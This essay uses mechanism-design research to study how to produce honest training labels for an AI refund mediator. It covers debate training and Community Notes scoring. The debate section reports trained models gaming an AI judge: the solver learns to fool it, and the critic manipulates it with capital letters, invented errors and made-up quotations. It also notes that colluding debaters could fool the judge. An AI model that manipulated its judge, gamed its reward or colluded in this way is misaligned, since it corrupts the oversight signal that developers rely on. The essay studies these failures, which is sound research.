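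A developer could apply Battaglini's idea in training by choosing which pairs of proposals each party compares. The buyer would compare settlements that differ only in the deadline. The seller would compare settlements in which the refund and deadline rise or fall together, such as $40 within 30 days and $30 within 20 days. She would label those pairs honestly because her preference matches the judge's. If the deadline were the same, she would choose the $30 refund over the $40 one.

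### Challenging a claim

Another approach is to let one party challenge the other and then test who lied. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that procedures with at most three stages can implement almost any rule for matching outcomes to facts, often with only two parties, if the parties can privately own something like money. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a buyer has ordered an item that turns out to be worth either $70 or $20 to him. Both parties know which, and the price should be half the value.

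1. The buyer announces the value. If the seller does not challenge him, he pays half of it.
2. If she challenges him, he pays a $25 fine and gets a new offer. He can buy the item for $25 if he announced $20, or for $75 if he announced $70.
3. If he accepts, the seller receives the new price and his fine. If he refuses, she also pays a $25 fine, and neither of them gets the item.

Suppose the item is worth $70 but the buyer announces $20. If the seller doesn't challenge him, he pays $10 and gains $60. If she does, he is fined $25 and offered the item for another $25. He will accept, because buying the item leaves him with a gain of $20 after the fine, while refusing leaves him with a loss of $25. The seller therefore challenges him, since she receives $50 instead of $10. The buyer ends up with $15 less than the $35 he would have gained by telling the truth.

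If the item is really worth $20, the buyer will refuse to pay $25 for it. A false challenge would then cost the seller $25, so she has no reason to make one. Honesty is the only equilibrium if both parties are rational and each knows that the other is.

In a refund dispute, the mediator could test a buyer's claim of severe damage by letting him either return the item or pay another $35 to keep it. A buyer whose item is wrecked would return it, but one who still has an item worth $60 would pay. The test works because the buyer's choice depends on what the item is worth to him. If he cared only about the size of the refund, he would make the same choice whether or not he had lied.

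Aghion and colleagues tested the procedure on 348 students in Melbourne, using tokens in place of dollars. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements. Yet buyers with a high-value item called it low-value 30.8% of the time. Many feared that the seller would challenge them even if they told the truth, which would turn a gain of 35 tokens into a loss of 25. A buyer who is certain that the seller would challenge a lie would still expect to earn more by lying if he thought she would challenge the truth more than a quarter of the time. At the challenge rates in the experiment, buyers earned more on average by telling the truth. When the researchers banned challenges to high announcements, lying fell sharply.

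When the information each party received about the item was 90% or 95% reliable, the share of lies rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. Even 99% reliability produced about as much lying as 95%. With this uncertainty, a challenge can make an honest buyer doubt his own information. If he believes the item is worth 20 and the seller challenges him, he may think that each of them is equally likely to be wrong. The item is then worth 45 to him on average, so he pays 25 for it, which makes false challenges profitable. A buyer and a seller arguing over a damaged parcel are likely to have far more doubt about its value than these parties had.

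Buyers may also retaliate. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation even against legitimate challenges. A buyer caught lying can refuse the new offer to hurt the seller, although this also costs the buyer money. A seller who expects this may not challenge the lie, which makes lying profitable. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from an earlier version of that study, which suggest that buyers would give up 17 to 46 cents to cost the seller a dollar. They set their own payoffs so that it would take 60 cents, which probably explains why their buyers seldom retaliated. Fehr and colleagues used their findings to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency.

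Even when buyers lie, the procedure can produce good training labels. A developer could label an item high-value if the buyer announces that it is, or if he accepts the new offer after the seller challenges a low announcement, and label every other item low-value. If buyers and sellers behaved as they did in the experiment without uncertainty, and there were equal numbers of each kind of item, about 96% of these labels would be correct, compared with 83% if the developer used only the announcements.

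### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, each party submits a figure and the judge must choose the one closer to the judge's own estimate. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) showed that the parties usually stay well apart. Supporters had expected them to move toward each other to avoid losing, because the judge cannot choose a figure in between.

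Suppose both parties expect the judge's estimate to follow a bell curve centred on $40, with a standard deviation of $10. The buyer wins when the estimate is above the midpoint of the two offers. If he raises his demand by $1, he gets $1 more in the half of cases he wins, which is worth 50 cents on average. But the midpoint also rises by 50 cents, which lowers his chance of winning by about two percentage points, and each loss costs him the whole gap between the offers. The gain and the cost are equal when

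gap = σ√(2π) = 10 × 2.507 ≈ $25

where σ is the standard deviation. The seller faces the same trade-off, so she offers about $27.50 and he asks for about $52.50. For most common distributions, Brams and Merrill find a gap of at least two standard deviations.

If the true loss is $40, every award is about $12.50 too high or too low, while a judge who awarded their own estimate would typically be off by $10. But the midpoint of the offers is exactly $40, so a judge who had estimated $55 could learn from the offers that this was probably too high. Gibbons models arbitrators who learn from offers, though parties who expect this have another reason to shade their offers. This is consistent with the no-information result because the judge has independent information. If that information were poor enough to make the standard deviation $40, the formula would put the offers $100 apart, which is as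 far as the scale allows.

Brams and Merrill (1986), in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, close the gap between the offers by combining final-offer arbitration with ordinary arbitration. The judge chooses the offer nearer to his estimate if the estimate falls between the two, and otherwise awards the estimate. Both parties then offer $40. If the buyer asked for $50 instead, he would lose money when the estimate fell between $40 and $45 and gain when it fell between $45 and $50. The estimate is more likely to fall in the lower range, so he would lose on average.

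Under the original rules, a party that dislikes risk makes a safer offer. Suppose the buyer would pay about $2.40 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $10, while the seller is indifferent to risk. If the buyer's dislike of risk does not depend on how much he has, he asks for about $46.50 and the seller offers about $26.90. The buyer wins 63% of the time, but the average refund falls slightly, to $39.20. A one-time buyer is more likely to dislike risk than a merchant who can spread it over thousands of disputes. According to *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015), Dickinson showed that optimism has the opposite effect, with parties who expect the judge to favour them making offers that are further apart.

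A training label that records the judge's choice between the two offers shows only whether the judge's estimate was above or below their midpoint. When neither party minds risk, the labels split evenly between $27.50 and $52.50, and the model is never trained on a proposal of $40. With the cautious buyer, 63% of the labels are the buyer's offer, although buyers receive slightly less. The midpoint of the offers is a more informative target, but the buyer's caution lowers that too, to about $36.70. A developer would do better to have the judge record an estimate before seeing either offer, and to train on that estimate.

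## Having the parties argue before a neutral judge

In final-offer arbitration, someone without a stake already supplies the label, but each party contributes only a number. A developer can instead have the buyer and seller produce evidence and criticise each other's claims before the judge writes the label the mediator trains on. Neither party rates anything, so a biased party can distort the label only by misleading the judge. The no-information result also doesn't apply when the evidence is verifiable, because what a party can show depends on what happened.

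### What silence tells a sceptical judge

Suppose a repair shop has given the buyer a written estimate of his loss, which is equally likely to be $20, $40, $60, $80 or $100. The judge knows that the buyer has the estimate and awards the expected loss. The buyer wants as much money as possible and can either show the estimate or withhold it.

1. If silence earned him the average of all five figures, $60, he would show an estimate of $80 or $100 and hide the lower ones.
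2. A judge who expects this concludes that a silent buyer has an estimate of $20, $40 or $60, and awards $40. A buyer with an estimate of $60 now does better to show it.
3. Silence then means $20 or $40, so the judge awards $30, and a buyer with an estimate of $40 shows it too.
4. Only the $20 estimate is left, so silence earns $20.

The judge learns every loss from the buyer alone, a result economists call unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and knows what evidence matters and what each party wants.

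The judge's knowledge matters as much as the judge's scepticism. Suppose half of all buyers never had the item inspected and cannot prove that they didn't. Some silent buyers then have no estimate to hide, and the judge's best award after silence is about $51. Buyers with estimates of $20 and $40 hide them and collect $51. Buyers without an estimate lost $60 on average, so they get about $9 too little.

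A naive judge draws no inference from silence and awards $60 whenever nobody shows an estimate. If only the buyer can show estimates, this judge awards too much for every loss below $60. But if the repair shop also sends the seller a copy, the seller will show estimates of $20 and $40, and the buyer will show those of $80 and $100. The judge then awards the right amount in every case, still without drawing any inference. The same would happen with a default other than $60, because whenever the default is wrong, one party gains by correcting it.

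Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace scepticism in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. It can also do so if the judge is trying to maximise the parties' total welfare, because any option that raises the total makes at least one party better off, and that party has a reason to point it out. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough to protect a naive judge. If the buyer and seller both have a photograph showing that the parcel carrier did nothing wrong, but both would rather see the carrier pay, neither will show it and the judge will blame the carrier.

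### When a second party makes the first reveal less

Showing evidence often costs money. Suppose a buyer says the seller sent him a broken item, and the judge sets his refund at $1 for each percentage point of her estimate that he is right. If he shows her nothing, her estimate is 50% and he gets $50. He has seen an engineer's findings that put the chance at 60%, and a certified copy for the judge would cost him $8. If the seller takes no part in the case, the buyer pays $8 to raise his refund by $10.

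Now a seller also takes part. If the item was intact, she can prove it half the time, and the refund is then $0. If she shows nothing, the judge's estimate of the chance that the item was damaged rises from 50% to 67%, because an innocent seller might well have had proof. The refund is then $66.67. The buyer, who believes the chance of damage is 60%, expects her to show nothing 80% of the time. He expects 0.8 × $66.67, or $53.33, if he keeps the findings to himself, and $60 if he shows them. The certified copy is now worth only $6.67 to him, so he doesn't buy it.

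Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove a general version. An informed party expects other people's evidence to move the judge's belief toward what that party already knows. If showing evidence is costly, the other side's evidence partly substitutes for a party's own, so each party shows less than it would alone. If hiding evidence is costly, the other side's evidence makes hiding less rewarding, so each party shows more. If neither is costly, adding a second party doesn't change what the first one shows.

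When showing evidence is costly, the judge can learn less from two opposed parties than from one. These results assume that the parties' evidence is independent given the truth, and that each party's payoff changes in proportion to the judge's belief. A buyer and a seller who hold copies of the same estimate violate the first assumption.

A marketplace can make documents easy to upload and can punish a party later found to have concealed something. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

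### Hidden numbers in Nottingham

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested how far unravelling goes in an experiment with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then reported the number, or guessed it if the sender had stayed silent. Senders earned more when receivers named a higher number, and receivers earned more when they were accurate. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1.

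Some receivers faced one sender and others faced two, each with a separate number. A receiver with two senders also chose a preferred one, who then had a 75% chance of being the one who earned money that round.

| Number | Revealed with one sender | Revealed with two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

With one sender, the hidden numbers averaged 1.85, but receivers guessed 2.29 on average. Senders who drew a 2 were therefore usually right to hide it. With two senders, the hidden numbers averaged 1.62, but the guesses fell only slightly, to 2.23. If each point is worth $20, as in the repair estimates, receivers overpaid silent senders by about $9 with one sender and $12 with two.

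Receivers were just as credulous when senders competed, but they earned more because they saw more of the numbers. When only one of the two senders revealed a number, receivers nearly always preferred that sender, so both senders had a reason to reveal numbers.

That incentive is weaker evidence for a refund dispute than it looks. Sheth's senders resembled two shops competing for a customer, each describing its own product, whereas a buyer and a seller disagree about one item, and the judge cannot drop one of them for being secretive. Participants also got no feedback between rounds, so receivers could not learn how low the hidden numbers were. A judge who later learned the truth in some disputes might become more sceptical.

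### Why advocates search harder

So far we have assumed that the parties already have their evidence, but often somebody has to look for it first. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model simply.

Suppose a marketplace hires investigators and cannot tell how hard they work, so it can base their pay only on the final decision. It refunds $100 if there is evidence only for the buyer, $0 if there is evidence only for the seller, and $50 if there is evidence for both or neither. Searching on behalf of one side takes an investigator $6 worth of effort and finds evidence 40% of the time.

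An investigator who works only for the buyer wins if she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A reward of $25 for winning gives her $6 on average, just enough to cover her effort. The same reward is also enough for the seller's investigator, so the marketplace pays $12 per dispute on average for both searches.

A single investigator is harder to motivate because conflicting findings cancel out. If he earns a bonus whenever the refund is $100 or $0, he will stop as soon as he finds evidence for one side, since evidence for the other would cost him the bonus. If he earns it for a $50 refund, he does best by not searching at all. The marketplace could make him commit to his searches before seeing any results, but it would then have to offer a $75 bonus to make him search for both sides. That costs $36 per dispute on average, three times as much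 as two advocates.

Beniers and colleagues add that evidence may arrive at different times. Once the buyer's investigator has found something, the seller's investigator can achieve at best a $50 refund, for which she earns nothing, so she gives up. The marketplace can pay for that outcome too, but it then rewards some investigators who did no work. Having the two sides search in turn avoids this waste, because the second investigator's reward can depend on what the first one found, but the procedure then takes longer or produces less evidence.

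The actual buyer and seller don't need a bonus. A seller facing a $100 refund has a reason to keep looking for evidence, because evidence that brings the refund down to $50 saves her $50. But the model assumes that investigators cannot hide what they find, and a seller can hide evidence that helps the buyer. Relying on the parties also means nobody searches when the search costs more than either party stands to gain.

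### Who has to prove the case

The burden of proof determines who wins when neither side proves anything. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which the parties present their cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates. The adversarial procedure does strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the burden of proof can be placed where it reveals the most information.

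As a simplified example, suppose half of disputed items were broken when the seller sent them. If the item was intact, the seller can prove it 80% of the time, because she usually photographs what she packs. If it was broken, the buyer can prove it only 20% of the time. When neither side has proof, the item was broken in four cases out of five, so the judge should find for the buyer. This puts the burden of proof on the seller. The judge errs only when the item was intact and the seller can't prove it, which is 10% of all disputes.

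Suppose an arbitrator investigates alone and finds proof half the time, whatever the truth is. The arbitrator then learns nothing from a failed investigation. Half of all disputes end without proof, and the arbitrator decides half of those wrongly, so the overall error rate is 25%.

In this example, the advantage comes entirely from the difference between the parties. If each could prove a good case half the time, both procedures would err in 25% of disputes. In a working version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributes the result to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more the judge gains from a further improvement in that party's information.

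### Training a model through debate

Hiring an arbitrator to label every output of a model in training would be too expensive. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI models argue against each other before a judge and using the judge's verdicts as the training reward. Most early experiments tested only whether a debate helped the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that it did when the debaters had information the judge lacked. That same year, Kenton and colleagues also studied debates without that advantage and reported more mixed results.

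Researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained a large model this way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward instead of human raters. Each round had four steps:

1. One player, Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
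2. Her opponent, Bob, reads it and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. A judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers run the judge eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour her, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

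Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. Both could reason privately at any length before writing. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

They compared this with training Alice on the judge's verdicts without a critic and with training her on the true answers. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers.

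The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as Alice learned to fool the judge, but with debate it stayed near its peak. A developer who lacks true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is much more useful. The comparison rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers. The researchers also warn that their analysis overstates the confidence that debate had the higher peak, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

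Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as developers do with preference labels, made Alice learn to fool the judge even faster. Using critics that did not train alongside Alice worked about as well as using no critic, or worse.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that after training the developer uses only Alice's first answer and discards Bob and any later turns. They compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who attacks every solution as hard as he can, whether it is right or wrong. They consider the procedure to be working correctly even if Bob lies, provided Alice learns to give correct answers.

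### A critic who learns to sway the judge

Bob learned to find real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did. He was rewarded only when the judge rejected her answer, so he ended up behaving the same way whether his instructions told him to argue against her or to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions.

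According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, he also began to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to manipulate the judge unless the developer restricts the players. However, the 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

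The way rewards work suggests why training can tolerate some manipulation but not too much. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of Alice's correct answers and 50% of her wrong ones. If Bob's bluffs lower both rates by 30 percentage points, correct answers still earn 40 points more than wrong ones, so Alice has the same incentive to be correct. If Bob wins every time, neither kind of answer earns anything, and she has no incentive to be correct.

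In one experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, then told both players to mislead it. At first Bob often missed Alice's obvious mistakes or conceded to flawed mathematics. Later in training he invented arithmetic errors, and the judge believed him. Alice still learned to ignore her instruction to give wrong answers, and her accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob. But Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

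With the weakened judge and ordinary instructions, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, although her replies also filled up with capital letters and accusations. Letting her reply brought no benefit with the normal judge.

Bob was much less successful at honest persuasion. He learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too erratic for him to learn from.

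Other results from 2026 are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, also made the answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

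### Buyers and sellers in place of trained critics

To apply the method to refunds, a developer would put the mediator in Alice's place. The mediator proposes a refund, the buyer's side argues that it is too low, the seller's side argues that it is too high, and a neutral judge decides whether the refund fits the loss. After training, the developer uses only the mediator's proposals.

The judge would have less evidence than in mathematics, where the problem contains everything needed to check a solution. The judge can check Bob's claim that Alice skipped a step by looking at her solution, but can't verify the seller's claim that the screen was intact when she packed it by rereading the file. Without evidence, two exactly opposed parties can again make false reports as easily as true ones, however well they argue. The finished mediator will also need documents from the parties in every new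 dispute, so they can still mislead it by withholding them.

Bob and Alice were equally skilled, since they were the same model, but a seller who handles disputes every week learns what persuades the judge, much as Bob did, while a one-time buyer does not. The resulting error would also favor smaller refunds, because an overly persuasive seller makes large refunds look worse than small ones, whereas an overly persuasive Bob made all of Alice's answers look worse. If the seller often convinces the judge that $40 is too much, while the buyer seldom shows that $25 is too little, the mediator will learn to offer $25.

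A marketplace could give both sides the same AI advocate. This would make them equally eloquent, but one side could still have more to spend on evidence. Suppose repair quotes for a $40 loss are spread evenly between $20 and $60, and the judge takes the midpoint between the buyer's highest quote and the seller's lowest. If the buyer can afford two quotes and the seller can afford 20, the buyer's highest will average about $47 and the seller's lowest about $22, so the refund will average about $34. A judge who knew how many quotes each side had collected could correct for this.

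Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model the same trade-off in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. Their adversarial court relies on each side's most favourable evidence, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties have better information but the investigator has no bias, so neither system is always better. Demougin and Deffains find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial system achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But what each side spends depends mainly on its wealth, so outcomes can be very unequal, and a system in which the state controls spending may be better overall.

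More argument does not always help either. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study parties who may test each other's evidence to persuade the court that the other side is hiding something. Without suitable safeguards, this testing makes the court's decisions worse. A marketplace could limit the length of submissions, as the researchers did with Bob, but a short limit would hurt whichever party has the more complicated case.

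The verdict can also harm human parties. Bob's false accusations did no lasting harm if Alice still learned mathematics, but when the verdict settles a real dispute and the judge believes a buyer's false accusation, the seller loses money. A developer could avoid this by training on closed disputes, with AI advocates arguing from the original documents.

The advocates must also be trying to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, since two AI models that colluded could easily fool the judge. A buyer and a seller who both want the carrier to pay will not criticise a proposal that blames it, so the developer would need a third advocate to argue for the carrier.

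Finally, the developer should record why the judge ruled as they did. In the burden-of-proof example, neither party proves anything in half of all disputes. The judge finds for the buyer in all of these and is wrong in one out of five. Those labels are the best available for sellers who usually photograph what they pack. A mediator trained on them would be too harsh on sellers in a market where photographs are rare, because a missing photograph there is much weaker evidence about the item.

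## Rewarding what both sides accept

A marketplace without a neutral judge can still look for proposals that buyers and sellers both rate well. The developer learns little from a buyer's approval of a large refund but more from a seller's, because the seller is going against her own interest. *Bridging* systems give credit only for approval shared by people who usually disagree. The largest is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts.

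### How Community Notes scores a note

Users write short notes about a post, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, who include members of X's Community Notes team, describe the core of the scoring system. It models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
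- i_u is the rater term, which is high for generous raters and low for harsh ones.
- i_n is the note term, which reflects how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The system learns all these numbers from the ratings. Users who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoints, which on X mostly line up with the political left and right. A note's score is its note term alone, and X normally shows a note only if its score is above 0.40.

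If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint. The note's score is the line's height at viewpoint zero, minus the general mean and the rater term.

Suppose the refund mediator used this system, with buyers at viewpoint +1, sellers at −1, a general mean of 0.2 and rater terms of zero. Two proposals get 20 ratings each:

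| | Buyers' ratings | Sellers' ratings | Plain average | Viewpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 16, all "helpful" | 4, all "not helpful" | 0.80 | +0.50 | 0.30 |
| Proposal B | 10, averaging 0.7 | 10, averaging 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Buyers love proposal A, and its plain average is higher than proposal B's. But its line runs from 0 at the sellers' end to 1 at the buyers' end, so its height in the middle is 0.5 no matter how many buyers rate it. Subtracting the general mean leaves 0.30, which is too low to pass. Proposal B passes because both sides like it mildly.

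Having no ratings from one side counts against a proposal. If no seller had rated proposal A, many different lines would fit the buyers' ratings. The system would choose among them by penalizing large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoints. It would attribute five-sixths of the buyers' enthusiasm to viewpoint, and the score would fall to 0.13.

### Accuracy, coverage and delay

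There is little evidence on how accurate Community Notes are. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Claims on these topics are unusually easy to check against medical sources, so the figure may not hold for other subjects.

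Coverage is much poorer. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted in the four years to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. In Selvam and colleagues' data from the same period, 88.1% of notes were still waiting for more ratings and only 4.0% had the status "not helpful", so raters had not rejected most of the unpublished notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives one reason. A note with few ratings scores low even if everyone likes it, because the score is roughly the sum of the note's ratings, with the other terms removed, divided by the number of ratings plus a constant.

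The delay matters on X because posts spread quickly. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about 50%, compared with less than 10% after about 48 hours. A developer who is only collecting training data can wait, but would still have to discard most proposals or collect far more ratings on each.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Even when all raters were honest, over 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished if the simulated ratings were as sparse as X's real ones. In a smaller simulation, where every rater rated every note, only 1.3% did. The simulations differed in other ways too, but missing ratings are probably a major reason helpful notes went unpublished.

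Using only one viewpoint axis may also hide some agreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. A marketplace operator already knows who is a buyer and who is a seller, so it doesn't have to infer the main division from the ratings.

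### Faking agreement

X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group can make its own accounts look like opponents who agree. In the method Selvam and colleagues describe, some of the accounts first rate ordinary notes as if they were on the left, and others as if they were on the right. Once the system has inferred opposing viewpoints for the two sets, all the accounts rate the target note as helpful.

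In a simulation, 100 such accounts reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 after rating 100 notes each. Up to 10.7% of recent notes that scored below the median would have needed fewer than 10 extra ratings to pass the threshold. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone plans to verify ten accounts.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose moderate buyers at viewpoint +0.5 all approve a proposal, and an extreme buyer at +1 rejects it. The rejection tilts the fitted line down toward the buyers' end, which raises its value at zero even though no seller has rated the proposal.

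Selvam and colleagues tested none of this on the live system, which has other defences. X looks for accounts that rate the same notes together, and it requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. It now also recalculates each note's score using only ratings it asked for, and holds back the note if this score differs too much from the original. If the system asked a random 1% of users for ratings, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. On a marketplace, a merchant posing as a buyer would have to make purchases. That costs more than a phone plan, but she could buy from herself.

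### Training a model to earn shared approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training language models to write notes that score well, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It would work as follows:

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings to calculate the note term that the scoring system would be expected to give.
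3. Use that number as the reward when training the writer.

People would still rate every finished note, and their ratings alone would decide what X shows.

X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer for three months, using a pipeline that searched the web, drafted notes and filtered out weak ones. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre rated the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. This advantage shrank toward both extremes, and faster on the right. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, both well below the 0.40 threshold. The difference in how many notes passed was not significant.

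X's team has come closer to the 2025 proposal. Miller and colleagues describe a writer that uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data to produce notes people are likely to find helpful. Another customised model predicts whether raters will approve a draft and rejects the weak ones. Miller and colleagues do not say whether the training used reinforcement learning. In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of ratings. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* likewise found that AI notes needed 304 ratings per success, compared with 908 for human notes.

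These results show that a model can learn to win approval across a political divide. The training's share of the success is unclear, because the writer also chooses promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that start badly. Miller and colleagues measured approval and speed, not accuracy.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) later used the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback" more loosely, for training on citations, which measure a paper's popularity rather than agreement between opposing sides.

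### Protecting the side that would lose

A developer can estimate what each side gains from the model and limit how badly either does, rather than requiring both to approve. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) maximises the welfare of whichever group is worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set welfare floors, maximising the average gain over a coin toss while keeping everyone's gain above a chosen minimum.

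Suppose the mediator faces two questions equally often. The first is whether the seller must send a replacement before the buyer returns the broken item, which is worth $40 to the buyer and costs the seller $24. The second is whether the buyer must supply photographs, which costs the buyer $4 in trouble and saves the seller $12. Always answering yes to both gives the highest combined value. The table shows how much each side gains, compared with a coin toss, from one question of each kind. The mediator requires photographs under every rule, and the rules differ only in how often it orders an early replacement.

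| Rule | Early replacements | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | $18 | −$6 | $12 |
| Nobody loses more than $3 | 87.5% | $13 | −$3 | $10 |
| Nobody loses | 75% | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| Best result for the worse-off side | 62.5% | $3 | $3 | $6 |

The last row shows the result of the MaxMin rule, which is also the result of setting the floor as high as possible. In this example, guaranteeing that nobody loses reduces the total by a third, and the MaxMin rule reduces it by half.

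Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a welfare floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare never rises as the floor goes up, and each further increase in the floor reduces it by at least as much as the one before. In their data on chatbot answers, the loss grew as the floor rose, and it came from a small number of people whose protection greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

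Both rules depend on what people report. MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, and people can exploit floors with similar lies. If the seller claims that an early replacement costs her $36 when it really costs $24, the rule that nobody may lose will require one only two-thirds of the time, and she will gain $2 instead of breaking even.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

None of the three methods finds the right amount in a dispute only about the size of a refund. Suppose buyers' average rating of a proposal rises steadily from 0 for no refund to 1 for $100, while sellers' average rating falls from 1 to 0. A $20 refund gets 0.2 from buyers and 0.8 from sellers, and an $80 refund gets the reverse. The middle of the line is 0.5 for every refund, so with a general mean of 0.2, each scores 0.30 regardless of the damage, and none passes.

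Now suppose a clear explanation adds 0.15 to both sides' ratings. A well-explained proposal then scores 0.45 and passes, whether it awards $20 or $80. A mediator trained on these scores would learn to explain its proposals clearly, but it would not learn how much to award.

The two rules based on welfare do no better. Compared with a coin toss between refunds of $0 and $100, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so only an average refund of $50 keeps both from losing. A developer could instead measure each side's gain against how it would fare by walking away, but then the refund depends on the parties' bargaining positions rather than the loss. With the earlier walk-away values of $30 for the buyer and $55 for the seller, the MaxMin rule awards $42.50. If the buyer could get $50 from his bank for the same damage, it awards $52.50.

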